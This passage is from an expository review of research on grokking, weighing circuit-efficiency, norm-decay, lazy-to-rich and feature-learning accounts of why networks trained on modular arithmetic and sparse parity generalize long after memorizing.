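Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. This fits the experiment in which Minegishi and colleagues got a memorizing network to generalize just by deleting weights. It also fits *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), which finds the same frequencies in the weights' path during training and in the finished network.

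There are two reasons for caution. In networks with tanh neurons, the extraction scored only about 1%, but it did just as badly after grokking. Those networks arrange their phases differently, so this failure is weak evidence about timing. The more serious problem is that the network may not rely on the phases that can be read from it. They could be a by-product of training that doesn't help it answer its memorized examples.

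### Why the training data favour waves

He et al. explain how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron, but they start by describing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a later paper, argues that this assumes the answer, and derives the waves from the training data instead.

If the numbers are arranged in a circle, adding a fixed first number, *a*, moves each second number, *b*, *a* places round the circle. In a complete addition table, each *b* then has exactly one answer, so the statistics that link *b* to the answer amount to this shift. The paper shows that when the weights are small, the largest useful terms in the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) depend on these shifts.

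Shifting a wave changes only its phase, while shifting most other patterns turns them into different ones. Waves are therefore the eigenvectors that all shifts share. As a result, the part of a neuron's input weights at one frequency affects its output weights only at that frequency, and vice versa. This leads to the separate equations that He and colleagues use for each frequency.

In this account, the time each frequency in a neuron takes to start growing rapidly depends on the initial weights. If even the fastest frequency takes too long, weight decay shrinks the whole neuron towards zero first.

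The paper checks its simplified equations against a real network trained on addition modulo 7. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. This is a small test, since it covers about 25 neurons and addition modulo 7 allows only three frequencies.

The result for XOR, an operation that compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, is more convincing. Its table doesn't consist of shifts around a circle, and the same reasoning predicts that the weights will form Hadamard patterns, which are made of +1s and −1s, instead of cosine waves. When the researchers trained a network on XOR with 64 numbers, its neurons did develop these patterns, which a theory that merely assumed waves could not have predicted.

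The argument is weakest at the stage of training when grokking happens. It treats the training data as a complete table with small random errors and describes the dominant part of the gradient while the weights are small. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does not claim that this approximation holds throughout training. The argument explains why waves begin to form, but not why a network that has memorized goes on to clean them up.

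### A sparse subnetwork takes over

The clearest evidence that the network builds a new circuit comes from sparse parity, a task in which the answer is the product of the values at three hidden positions in a string of 40. Merrill and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 such strings. At each point in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, stopping just before any prediction changed. The remaining neurons were the *active subnetwork*.

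The active subnetwork was large during memorization and shrank to a handful of neurons at the moment the network began to generalize. In five runs, it ended up with six neurons three times and eight neurons twice. Three positions that are each +1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can each detect one combination, while a more compact design needs six. Merrill and colleagues suspect the networks learned these two solutions. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the runs produced it.

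Until shortly before the transition, the incoming and outgoing weights of the neurons that remained at the end of training were no larger on average than those of the others. These weights then grew rapidly, while most of the network decayed. The neurons most active during memorization, which later died out, also grew slightly before the transition. The pattern was the same with weaker weight decay and with four hidden positions instead of three.

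This is good evidence that different neurons produce the network's predictions before and after it generalizes, but weaker evidence that the later neurons had no useful structure earlier. Merrill and colleagues tracked only the overall size of each neuron's weights, and a small neuron could already have had its largest weights on the three input positions that determine the answer. This is quite plausible, because earlier work on sparse parity, which they mention, found measurable progress before the jump.

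### Are the parts new?

Merrill and colleagues describe two largely separate sets of neurons, while He and colleagues describe a single set that gradually becomes more orderly during training. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement, since the parity solution leaves nearly all the neurons free for memorization. In the two-layer networks that Swaroop trained on addition, more than 90% of the neurons were strongly periodic by the end of training, so many neurons must have belonged to both circuits.

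But even in modular addition, some networks look more like the parity case. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes a network of 2,000 neurons trained on addition modulo 113 with a tenth of the labels corrupted. Weight decay shrank most of the neurons towards zero, and the few that grew were each tuned closely to one frequency. The correctly labelled examples drove almost all of that growth. The paper doesn't establish whether the neurons that grew were idle while the network memorized.

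It is less clear whether the algorithm was present from the start in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. They write that the key frequencies were unused during memorization, but the excluded loss measures what reaches the logits, whereas Swaroop looked at the weights. A frequency can have the right phases in the weights and still contribute too little to affect the answers. Varma and colleagues remark that the key frequencies in this kind of transformer are typically the ones that were strongest in the initial random weights. If so, this transformer also builds on structure in its initial weights.

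Competition within neurons doesn't fully explain the transformer either. In the two-layer networks, different neurons end up with different frequencies, which together cover roughly the whole range, but the transformer drops about 50 of its 56 frequencies. Much of the selection may happen in the embedding, which supplies input to all the neurons, so a frequency eliminated there would be unavailable to every neuron.

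There is good evidence so far that networks trained on sparse parity build the generalizing circuit from parts that played no role before, but rather little evidence of this in modular addition. A more direct test would be to take a network at the end of memorization, delete the leading wave from each neuron, and measure training accuracy. If accuracy collapsed, the network would have been using the beginnings of the generalizing circuit to memorize. If it held up, those waves would have been present in the weights without contributing to memorization.

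## Why would training give up a solution that already fits the data?

A network that has memorized its training examples can still reduce the sum of its loss and weight penalty. Varma and colleagues argue that this is why training gives up the memorized solution. If the generalizing circuit can produce the same logits with smaller weights, strengthening it while weakening the memorizing circuit lowers the penalty without raising the loss.

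They call this property **circuit efficiency**: how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. In their theory, three conditions are enough for grokking:

1. The network can fit its training examples with either of two circuits, and only one of them also works on unseen examples.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit is learned more slowly.

Without the second condition, training would not replace the memorizing circuit. Without the third, the network would generalize right away.

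### A model made of two lookup tables

To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated them without a neural network. Each circuit is a fixed table. The generalizing table, o_G, gives a score of 1 to the right answer for every input. The memorizing table, o_M, does this only for training inputs, and for unseen inputs it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The logits are

w_G · o_G + w_M · o_M

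and training can change only the two strengths, w_G and w_M. On a training example, the right answer gets w_G + w_M, so the loss depends only on the sum. On an unseen example, the right answer gets w_G and a wrong one gets w_M.

Each circuit's strength is the product of two *subweights*. The gradient on one subweight is proportional to the other, so a circuit grows slowly at first if both subweights are small. In the simulation, one subweight of each circuit starts at 0. The other starts at 1 for the memorizing circuit and 0.005 for the generalizing one, so the memorizing circuit initially grows 40,000 times as fast.

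A circuit of strength w has a parameter norm of w^(1/κ) · P, where P is its norm at strength 1. A lower P means a more efficient circuit. The exponent is 1/κ because, in a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Making the output w times as large therefore requires multiplying every weight by w^(1/κ).

With P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, the simulation produced the usual grokking curves. The memorizing circuit grew first. The generalizing circuit became noticeable around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorizing one, and the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues raised P_G to 4, the test loss never fell. When they let both circuits learn at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

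This shows that the argument is consistent, which is all they claim. They assume that the generalizing circuit is learned slowly, and they list the cause of this in real networks as an open question.

### Does the memorizing circuit shrink to nothing?

In this model, the answer depends on κ. Suppose P_G = 1, P_M = 2, and the two strengths have to add up to 4. If the squared norms of the circuits add, the penalty is proportional to

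w_G^(2/κ) + 4 · w_M^(2/κ)

For κ = 1, this is w_G² + 4w_M². Relying entirely on memorization gives a penalty of 64, and relying entirely on the generalizing circuit gives 16. The penalty is lowest, at 12.8, for a mixture with w_G = 3.2 and w_M = 0.8. Because each circuit's penalty grows with the square of its strength, a small contribution from the inefficient circuit adds little.

For κ = 2, the penalty is w_G + 4w_M. Every unit of strength moved from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one now lowers the penalty by 3, so the penalty is smallest when w_G = 4 and w_M = 0, where it equals 4. The earlier mixture gives a penalty of 6.4.

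Varma and colleagues prove the general rule. If κ is below 2, the best strengths are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), so every circuit has some strength. If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit has any. For κ = 1 the exponent is −2, so doubling P cuts the strength to a quarter, which matches the strengths of 3.2 and 0.8 above.

| κ | Exponent of P | Generalizing strength | Memorizing strength |
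|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 (the value in the simulation) | −3 | 3.56 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | −6 | 3.94 | 0.06 |
| 2 or more | – | 4 | 0 |

In every row, the right answer has the highest logit on unseen examples, so test accuracy would be 100%. All four rows therefore show takeover, but only the last shows removal. The theory predicts takeover when the generalizing circuit is more efficient, but it doesn't guarantee that the memorizing circuit disappears.

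Takeover may also fail to start when κ is above 2. For κ = 3 and the same values of P, moving strength to the generalizing circuit lowers the penalty only if that circuit already has more than 1/64 of the memorizing circuit's strength. Below that ratio, weight decay pushes the generalizing circuit's strength back towards zero. The theorem describes the lowest point of the total loss, which training may not reach.

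It is hard to say which row applies to a real transformer. If the theory is taken literally, a network with several layers has a κ above 2, which would rule out a lasting mixture. But the theorem assumes that the circuits produce identical logits on the training data, and the penalty is calculated as if they had separate weights. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the two circuits very likely shared weights, so their squared norms would not simply add. Varma and colleagues leave the question to experiment.

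### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues use the amount of training data to explain why the generalizing circuit should be the efficient one. When a new example is added to the training set, a generalizing circuit always gives the right answer already, so its weights can stay much as they are. A memorizing circuit nearly always gets the new example wrong and needs more parameter norm to fit it. As the dataset grows, memorization therefore becomes less efficient, while the efficiency of the generalizing circuit stays the same.

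For a handful of examples, memorization should be cheaper. Somewhere above that, the two are equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this point the **critical dataset size**. A simplified calculation shows how it works. If every memorized example added the same amount m to the squared norm, then for D examples

P_M² = m · D, and the critical size is P_G² / m

With κ = 1, the ratio w_G / w_M would equal D divided by the critical size, so the mixture of 3.2 and 0.8 would correspond to a training set four times the critical size. The actual penalty for memorization need not grow linearly with D. It only has to keep rising for the argument to hold.

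The strength of weight decay does not appear in this calculation. Stronger decay multiplies the whole penalty, which makes all logits smaller but doesn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty. The critical size should therefore be the same for weak and strong decay. This is a fairly bold prediction, since the strength of decay has a large effect on how soon networks grok.

Some tables may be smaller than the critical size. That could be why networks never generalized on a few operations in the 2022 experiments, although nobody has measured the critical size for those operations.

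### Four tests

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the same task that Nanda and colleagues used.

Testing how each circuit's efficiency depends on dataset size requires networks that contain only one of the circuits. The memorizing networks were trained on random labels, which leave no rule to find. The generalizing networks were trained on large datasets. Of these, the experiments used only networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from waves in a+b−c. The experiments then varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed.

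The memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach the same logit as the dataset grew. For the generalizing networks, the norm did not depend on dataset size. Both results match the prediction, but results varied a great deal across seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

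Random labels probably also overstate how hard it is to memorize real sums, because a network can no longer store (a, b) and (b, a) together. If real sums are easier to memorize, the true critical size is larger than the estimate from comparing these two groups of networks.

**Ungrokking.** If training favors the generalizing circuit only because the dataset is large, shrinking the dataset should reverse the outcome. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table, then continued training on a small part of it, which in one set of runs ranged from 390 to 1,494 of the 12,769 pairs. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but when few enough pairs remained, accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero. They call this *ungrokking*.

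The smaller set contained only examples from the larger one, and the generalizing circuit already answered them correctly. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which networks often lose old skills when they train on new material. Any change in the network is therefore difficult to explain without some pressure like the one the theory describes.

Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiment with different strengths of weight decay. The accuracy curves almost coincided, falling sharply at nearly the same dataset size. They also found ungrokking on many of nine further tasks, and for most of these the turning point again did not depend on the strength of decay. This independence is probably the best evidence for the theory, because a general preference for small weights would not obviously predict it.

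Near the critical dataset size, the circuits are about equally efficient. Training might then settle on one of them, or end in a mixture with middling test accuracy, which is called semi-grokking. The theory allows either outcome, so this prediction was less risky than the others.

Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83%, long after they had fitted the training data. Many others stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully. One network with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly, and its test accuracy rose to 100%.

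Varma and colleagues guess that such a network first finds one generalizing circuit and later a more efficient one, and that many of the six would have generalized fully with more training. If so, semi-grokking is only weak evidence for a lasting mixture. The ungrokking runs are more useful because they converge much faster. As the dataset shrank, the share of the logits that came from memorization rose smoothly, and the ratio between the two circuits changed by six orders of magnitude. If one circuit always displaced the other completely, the share would have jumped instead. However, this measure of each circuit's share tends to attribute memorized answers to the generalizing circuit.

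The two kinds of experiment also give different critical sizes. Networks that started from a generalizing solution kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore describe the critical dataset size as "an oversimplified concept".

In the runs on small datasets, starting from the generalizing solution also led to a lower training loss than starting from random weights. Training from scratch had evidently not reached the best available solution. This could be the trap described above, in which a generalizing circuit that starts too small never grows, but slow learning on small datasets would produce much the same result.

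### Limits of the theory

Varma and colleagues regard the dependence on weight decay as the biggest limitation of their theory, since some networks grok without it. They speculate that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a failure that the theory does not cover. After about 10 million steps without weight decay, a network lost its ability to generalize. Its training dataset had not changed, so a change in relative efficiency can't explain the loss, although it resembles ungrokking.

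The theory also considers only one scarce resource, parameter norm. Circuits may compete for other things, such as room in the residual stream, and they can interfere with each other's outputs.

Varma and colleagues also assume that the possible circuits fall into two clusters, one fast to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. This assumption bears more directly on replacement, and it makes the transition sharp. If a range of intermediate circuits existed, training could move through them and test performance would improve gradually.

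Two findings give some reason to doubt the gap. He and colleagues found that memorizing networks already contained an imperfect version of the final waves, which might well count as an intermediate circuit. The long plateaus in the semi-grokking runs also suggest several steps, though Varma and colleagues interpret these as different circuits within the generalizing cluster. The basic argument about efficiency would still hold if there were a continuous range of circuits, but training would then gradually improve one mechanism, and "replacement" would describe that poorly.

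### How long the takeover takes

Circuit efficiency gives a reason why the generalizing circuit takes over but does not predict when. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the delay from how fast the weights shrink.

In AdamW, each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Once the network has memorized its examples, the loss is low, and this shrinkage has the larger effect on the norm. The squared parameter norm then falls by a roughly constant fraction γ per step. If it has to fall from V_mem, its value at memorization, to V_post, its value after grokking, then

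delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the weights shrink by 0.1% per step and the squared norm by about 0.2%. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the squared norm fell from about 3,700 to about 300. The formula gives a delay of about 1,250 steps, and the measured average was 1,000.

The agreement is a little weaker than it looks. The closer prediction assumes shrinkage of 0.2% per step, which is the rate weight decay would produce by itself. Truong and colleagues measured 0.14% per step in these runs, which would give a delay of about 1,800 steps.

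Across 49 runs with seven values of p, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The law ranks the runs well but underestimates how much their delays differ. From p = 53 to p = 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004 steps, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585.

The law also implies that, for a given norm ratio, the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay. Truong and colleagues found this roughly true for weight decay between 0.1 and 1. After they corrected for the norms, the delay at 0.1 was still about 1.4 times as long as the law predicts from the runs at 1.

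Other experiments suggest a weaker dependence on weight decay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to generalize at a weight decay of 1 and 98,000 at 0.1, a factor of 7 instead of the 10 that the law predicts. Kataria's fitted formula implies a factor of only 4.4. These figures do not refute the law, because they include the time to memorize and the norm ratio also changes with weight decay, but they do mean that one should not expect a tenfold change in practice.

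Kataria also found that the speed at which the norm fell predicted when a network would generalize, but the norm at memorization did not. This fits the law fairly well. Under the law, the delay depends directly on the rate of shrinkage but only on the logarithm of the norm, so doubling V_mem in the example above would add about 350 steps.

The law is of little use outside a certain range of weight decay. Truong and colleagues saw no grokking in 20 runs at strengths of 0.01 or less, but these runs lasted 15,000 steps, and the law implies much longer delays. At a strength of 5, none of ten networks grokked, because the decay was too strong for them to memorize first. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found a similar pattern in a tiny network trained on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. So even if the strength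 of decay does not affect the critical dataset size, it largely determines whether a run of limited length will grok.

The best evidence that the norm matters comes from interventions. In a follow-up, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the same group let networks memorize and then either held the norm fixed or switched off weight decay. None of the six altered networks grokked, while all three unaltered ones did. The experiment is small, but unlike the correlations, it tests causation directly.

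The follow-up also weakens the original account. A smaller norm is not enough to produce the transition, because shrinking all the weights in proportion makes the logits smaller without changing which answer is highest. The direction of the weights must also change. It turned about 47 degrees after memorization in networks that grokked, but only about 12 degrees in the altered networks. The total norm therefore tracks when the transition happens.

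The revised law also replaces the theoretical shrinkage rate with one measured for each type of network. After the researchers calibrated it on a single setting, its predictions for 26 other runs were off by 17.7% on average, about as much as identical runs differ from each other.

The law fails for sparse parity, or at least stops applying. In 15 runs, the networks learned to answer unseen strings as early as the training strings, or slightly earlier, and the squared norm then rose to between 1.6 and 2 times its value at memorization. Truong and colleagues first counted this as a success, since the law predicts a delay only when the norm falls. But the law assumes that weight decay dominates after memorization, and here it did not. The follow-up therefore places sparse parity outside the theory's range.

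Merrill and colleagues observed grokking on sparse parity with a training set of only 1,000 strings, so the task itself is not the reason. Whether a norm gap exists depends on the network and the amount of data, and predicting the gap from the law requires measurements from the run.

*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, 2026) derives the timing another way. It models the possible solutions as nested regions, with random initial weights on an outer shell, memorizing solutions on a shell inside it, and generalizing solutions at the core. The delay is the time training takes to move from the inner shell to the core, and it depends on batch size as well as learning rate and weight decay.

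### How large a network must be to grok

All of these accounts start from a network that memorizes first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied when that happens. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime, with half of each table for training, and compared two learning times:

- the *memorization time*, which is the number of epochs (passes through the training data) a network needs to fit random labels with the same information content as the real training set
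- the *generalization time*, which is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions

A network that can generalize sooner than it can memorize should show no delay in generalization. Larger networks do both faster, but memorization speeds up more. Above a certain size, memorization should therefore come first and grokking should appear.

A network can be large enough to store its training set and still not grok. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples and about 43,000 bits of labels, so roughly 55,000 parameters should be enough to store them. Networks somewhat larger than this still generalized without delay because they did not have enough time to memorize the training set.

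The memorization time depends mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill:

memorization time ≈ 12 · e^(11.1 f) epochs

A network with twice the necessary capacity (f = 0.5) would take about 3,100 epochs to memorize the data, while one with ten times the necessary capacity (f = 0.1) would take only about 37.

For each of the ten primes from 97 to 139, Song and Ye predicted that grokking would begin at the network size where the two times were equal. They compared this with the smallest size at which all ten random seeds showed a delay. The predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted. This error varied with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each new setting.

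The delays near the threshold were also very short. The shortest delay among ten seeds was often between one and five epochs, while delays in the best-known examples of grokking last thousands of steps. Comparing learning times therefore predicts whether memorization or generalization comes first, but not whether a long plateau will follow.

Song and Ye also extrapolated their fitted formulas to larger primes, where memorization is slower because half the table contains more examples. The formulas predict that above about p = 168, no network size would show a delay with every seed. This was roughly right, with five exceptions at p = 173, 181 and 191 and none among the sizes they tried at 193, 197 and 199. Some delay still occurred in 30 of 190 runs at p = 199.

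These results give some support to Varma and colleagues' third condition, that the generalizing circuit must be slower to learn, because Song and Ye measured the speeds instead of assuming them. The measurement is imperfect, since a network learning real divisions may also memorize some of them, which could affect its generalization time. Still, whether memorization comes first depends on the size of the network and of the dataset, even when the task stays the same. A network that generalizes without delay may never build a complete memorizing circuit for the generalizing circuit to replace.

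## Can delayed generalization happen without two competing circuits?

A single mechanism could produce the same curves. The network would first fit its training examples using its initial *features*, the internal values that its output layer reads. The features would then improve slowly until the same method also worked on unseen examples. Several groups have proposed accounts like this, but they disagree about why the features improve slowly.

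### Lazy and rich learning

Training is *lazy* when a network fits its data while its features barely move, and *rich* when the features change to suit the task. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network groks when it starts out lazy and becomes rich late. In the lazy regime, the output for an input x follows

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

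where w₀ is the initial weights and ∇f measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. These responses stay fixed, so training can only choose how much of each one to use.

A network is lazy if tiny changes to its weights are enough to fit the data. A network becomes lazy if it is very wide, if its initial weights are large, or if its output is multiplied by a large number α. Kumar and colleagues mostly vary α, because it leaves the initial weights alone.

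The main example is a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function of D input numbers. The network needs on the order of D² training examples if its features are fixed, but only about D if it learns them. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 against 100, ignoring constants. With a training set between those sizes, the network can generalize only if its features change. In a run without weight decay, it first fitted the training data partly with a linear function of the input, which is useless for a quadratic target, and the test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the neurons began to line up with the direction that determines the answer, and the test loss fell.

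Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it made the delay disappear. Lowering α to 0.15 also nearly eliminated the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analyzed. Laziness and weight decay had opposite effects on the delay. Raising the decay from 1 to 5 removed it, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) also connect grokking to this change of regime. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), training quickly approaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts towards smaller weights while still fitting the data. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to poor initialization and reports that smaller initial weights or larger target values remove the delay.

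The evidence is weakest for the transformer. Kumar and colleagues found that its loss soon departed from the lazy approximation, although it still grokked. They conclude that the change from lazy to rich is sufficient but not necessary for grokking. The effect of α doesn't settle the question either, because scaling the output also changes how large the weights must be to produce a given logit. The circuit-efficiency theory would therefore probably predict some effect on the delay too.

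### Features move before the network generalizes

If features barely changed before grokking, a measure of their quality should stay flat until test accuracy rises. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by dividing each network into its final linear layer, the *readout*, and everything before it, which produces the *representation*.

They group the representations of all inputs by correct answer and project them onto random directions. The *critical dimension* is roughly the smallest number of directions at which the groups are linearly separable at least half the time. A lower value means a better-organized representation.

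The critical dimension fell throughout training in multilayer perceptrons and transformers, on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. About 20–80% of the total fall on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise, compared with 5–50% on test examples. The test range is more informative, because a network that only memorized could also organize its training examples better. At 5%, the features had barely changed before test accuracy rose, but at 50% the lazy account is clearly wrong. Swaroop's finding that the phases were mostly right before grokking is also evidence against the lazy account.

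Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to the readout learning faster than the representation, so that it settles on a fit to the training examples before the representation is good enough for unseen ones. They measure how well the representation supports learning the right labels, separately for training and test examples. Before grokking, the score was much higher for training examples than for test examples, and the difference shrank as the network generalized. The difference was much smaller in networks that did not grok, but most of these comparisons changed both the amount of training data and the output scale.

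The same measurements cast doubt on a well-known example of grokking that Kumar and colleagues included in their evidence. It uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. To get grokking there, researchers make the initial weights several times larger than normal and train on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that the representation got worse before test accuracy rose, and that accuracy ended at only about 80%. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay vanished. This late improvement probably has little to do with grokking in arithmetic.

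### Where the signal for better features comes from

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) tries to derive the switch to feature learning from the gradient, for a two-layer network trained on squared error. The theory has three stages.

1. **Lazy learning.** The hidden neurons still compute random features, and the output layer learns to fit the training answers with them.
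2. **Independent feature learning.** The gradient that reaches the hidden layer now carries information about the answers, and each neuron learns a feature without regard to the others.
3. **Interactive feature learning.** Neurons with similar features push each other apart, and the gradient concentrates on features that are still missing.

In the second stage, each neuron climbs towards a peak of the function

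E(w) = ½ ‖Ỹᵀ σ(Xw)‖²

where w is the neuron's incoming weights, X the training inputs, σ the neuron's activation function and Ỹ the training answers with their average subtracted. E is large when the neuron's output varies systematically with the right answer. For addition modulo an odd number M, with neurons that square their input and the complete table as training data, Tian proves that every peak is a wave of a single frequency. Waves are also economical. For M = 71, 140 neurons are enough to reproduce the table, while storing each sum in its own neuron would take 5,041.

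At the end of the first stage, weight decay keeps the output layer from fitting the answers perfectly, which would leave no error to send back to the hidden layer. The remaining signal is proportional to the strength of the decay. In Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71 with 40% of the table, networks grokked with a decay of 0.0002 but not without it. The output weights changed first and the hidden weights later.

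Tian concludes that overfitting must come first because it supplies the gradient from which features grow, but this is too strong even by the theory's own equations. If the output weights start small enough, a useful signal reaches the hidden layer at the start of training, and initializing them at zero sped up feature learning in Tian's experiments. Tian's first stage also differs from the three-stage account of He and colleagues, who found that one frequency already stood out in each neuron when memorization ended.

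### Grokking without weight decay

The 2022 division run grokked without weight decay, so something else must have kept its features changing. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) studied a similar transformer on the same task. The model fitted the training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000.

In between, training repeatedly went through a cycle that Thilak and colleagues call a *slingshot*. The weights of the last layer grew quickly while the features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the weights stopped growing and the features changed rapidly. Test accuracy usually jumped around the time of a slingshot. They found slingshots with Adam and similar optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, but not with ordinary gradient descent.

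Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, ε, so steps can be large even when gradients are tiny. A larger ε prevents this. When Thilak and colleagues raised ε to 0.00001, the slingshots disappeared and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps.

This experiment doesn't isolate the slingshots, because a large ε also slows ordinary learning once the gradients are small. Slingshots also can't be necessary for grokking in general, because Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its parameter norm rose. Their test set had only about 53 sums.

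In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute other networks' failure to grok without weight decay partly to a rounding error. The *softmax*, the function that turns logits into probabilities, computes e^z for each logit z and divides by the sum. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. If a wrong answer's logit is 16 below the right one, its term in the sum is e⁻¹⁶, or about 0.00000011, times the right answer's, and rounding removes it. Once this happens for all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient on the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

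Networks reach this point because, after memorizing the training data, they keep lowering the loss by making their logits larger. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient then pointed largely in the direction that scales up the existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.9, where 1 means identical.

They tested the two parts of this explanation separately. To prevent the rounding error, they replaced e^z with a function that grows in a straight line:

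s(z) = z + 1 if z ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − z) if z < 0

With this change, networks grokked on addition modulo 113 using 40% of the table and no weight decay, where they otherwise stayed at chance. Their parameter norm rose substantially. Their output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those of networks trained with weight decay, although Prieto and colleagues call this result very superficial.

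To prevent the scaling, they removed from every gradient g the part that points along the weights θ:

g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without overfitting first. In a separate comparison on addition, the method was faster than the best weight decay setting, and training and test accuracy reached 100% almost together. These results are hard to reconcile with Tian's claim that overfitting must come first.

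The result also seems to conflict with the follow-up by Truong and colleagues, in which holding the norm fixed stopped networks from grokking. Timing may explain the difference. Truong and colleagues intervened after memorization, when the loss was already low, while Prieto and colleagues changed the gradient from the first step. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal role of the norm unclear, and that still seems right. A falling norm can help a network escape a memorized solution, but networks can also generalize, with or without delay, while the norm holds steady or rises.

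Prieto and colleagues also found a limit to the lazy account. No value of α produced grokking in deeper networks, or in networks trained with softmax and without regularization. Changing α affected the length of the delay only in networks that would have generalized anyway.

### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found a similar late jump in a *kernel machine*. This kind of model answers a new question by comparing it with every training example and weighting the known answers by similarity. It normally has fixed features, so Mallinar and colleagues added a way to learn them. Their procedure repeats three steps:

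1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training examples.
2. Measure which combinations of inputs its outputs respond to most, and store the result in a matrix M.
3. Use M to redefine similarity, then start again.

In one version, the similarity between two inputs x and x′ is (xᵀMx′)². At the start, M encodes no relationship between different numbers. Two sums then have a similarity of 4 if they are identical, 1 if they share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. These similarities are enough to fit the training examples perfectly but are almost no help with new ones.

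On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy and test loss hardly changed for the first eight rounds. Then accuracy rose quickly to 100%. The training loss was zero in every round, so it did not predict the rise. The test error on the right answer's output also stayed flat, so averaging over 61 answers had not hidden steady progress.

The matrix M, however, had been changing from the beginning. For addition, part of it gradually became *circulant*, which means that each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. The entry linking two numbers then depends only on the difference between them. If the entries follow a wave, the squared similarity between the sums a+b and a′+b′ contains the term

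cos(w((a+b) − (a′+b′)))

which is largest when the two sums have the same answer. The machine can therefore borrow the answer from training examples that share no number with the new one. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical support for the view that circulant features make a kernel machine carry out the Fourier algorithm found in neural networks.

Two circuits could hardly compete here, because the procedure uses neither gradient descent nor weight decay, and it fits a new predictor every round, carrying only M forward. Test accuracy jumps because a single set of features gradually improves. This shows that a sharp late rise in test accuracy is not evidence of two circuits. It doesn't show that neural networks work the same way, although Mallinar and colleagues found the same circulant structure in the weights of networks trained on modular arithmetic, where it also developed gradually.

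### Rival accounts, or one process at two levels?

The accounts differ in what they imply for each sense of replacement.

| Account | Takeover | Removal | New construction |
|---|---|---|---|
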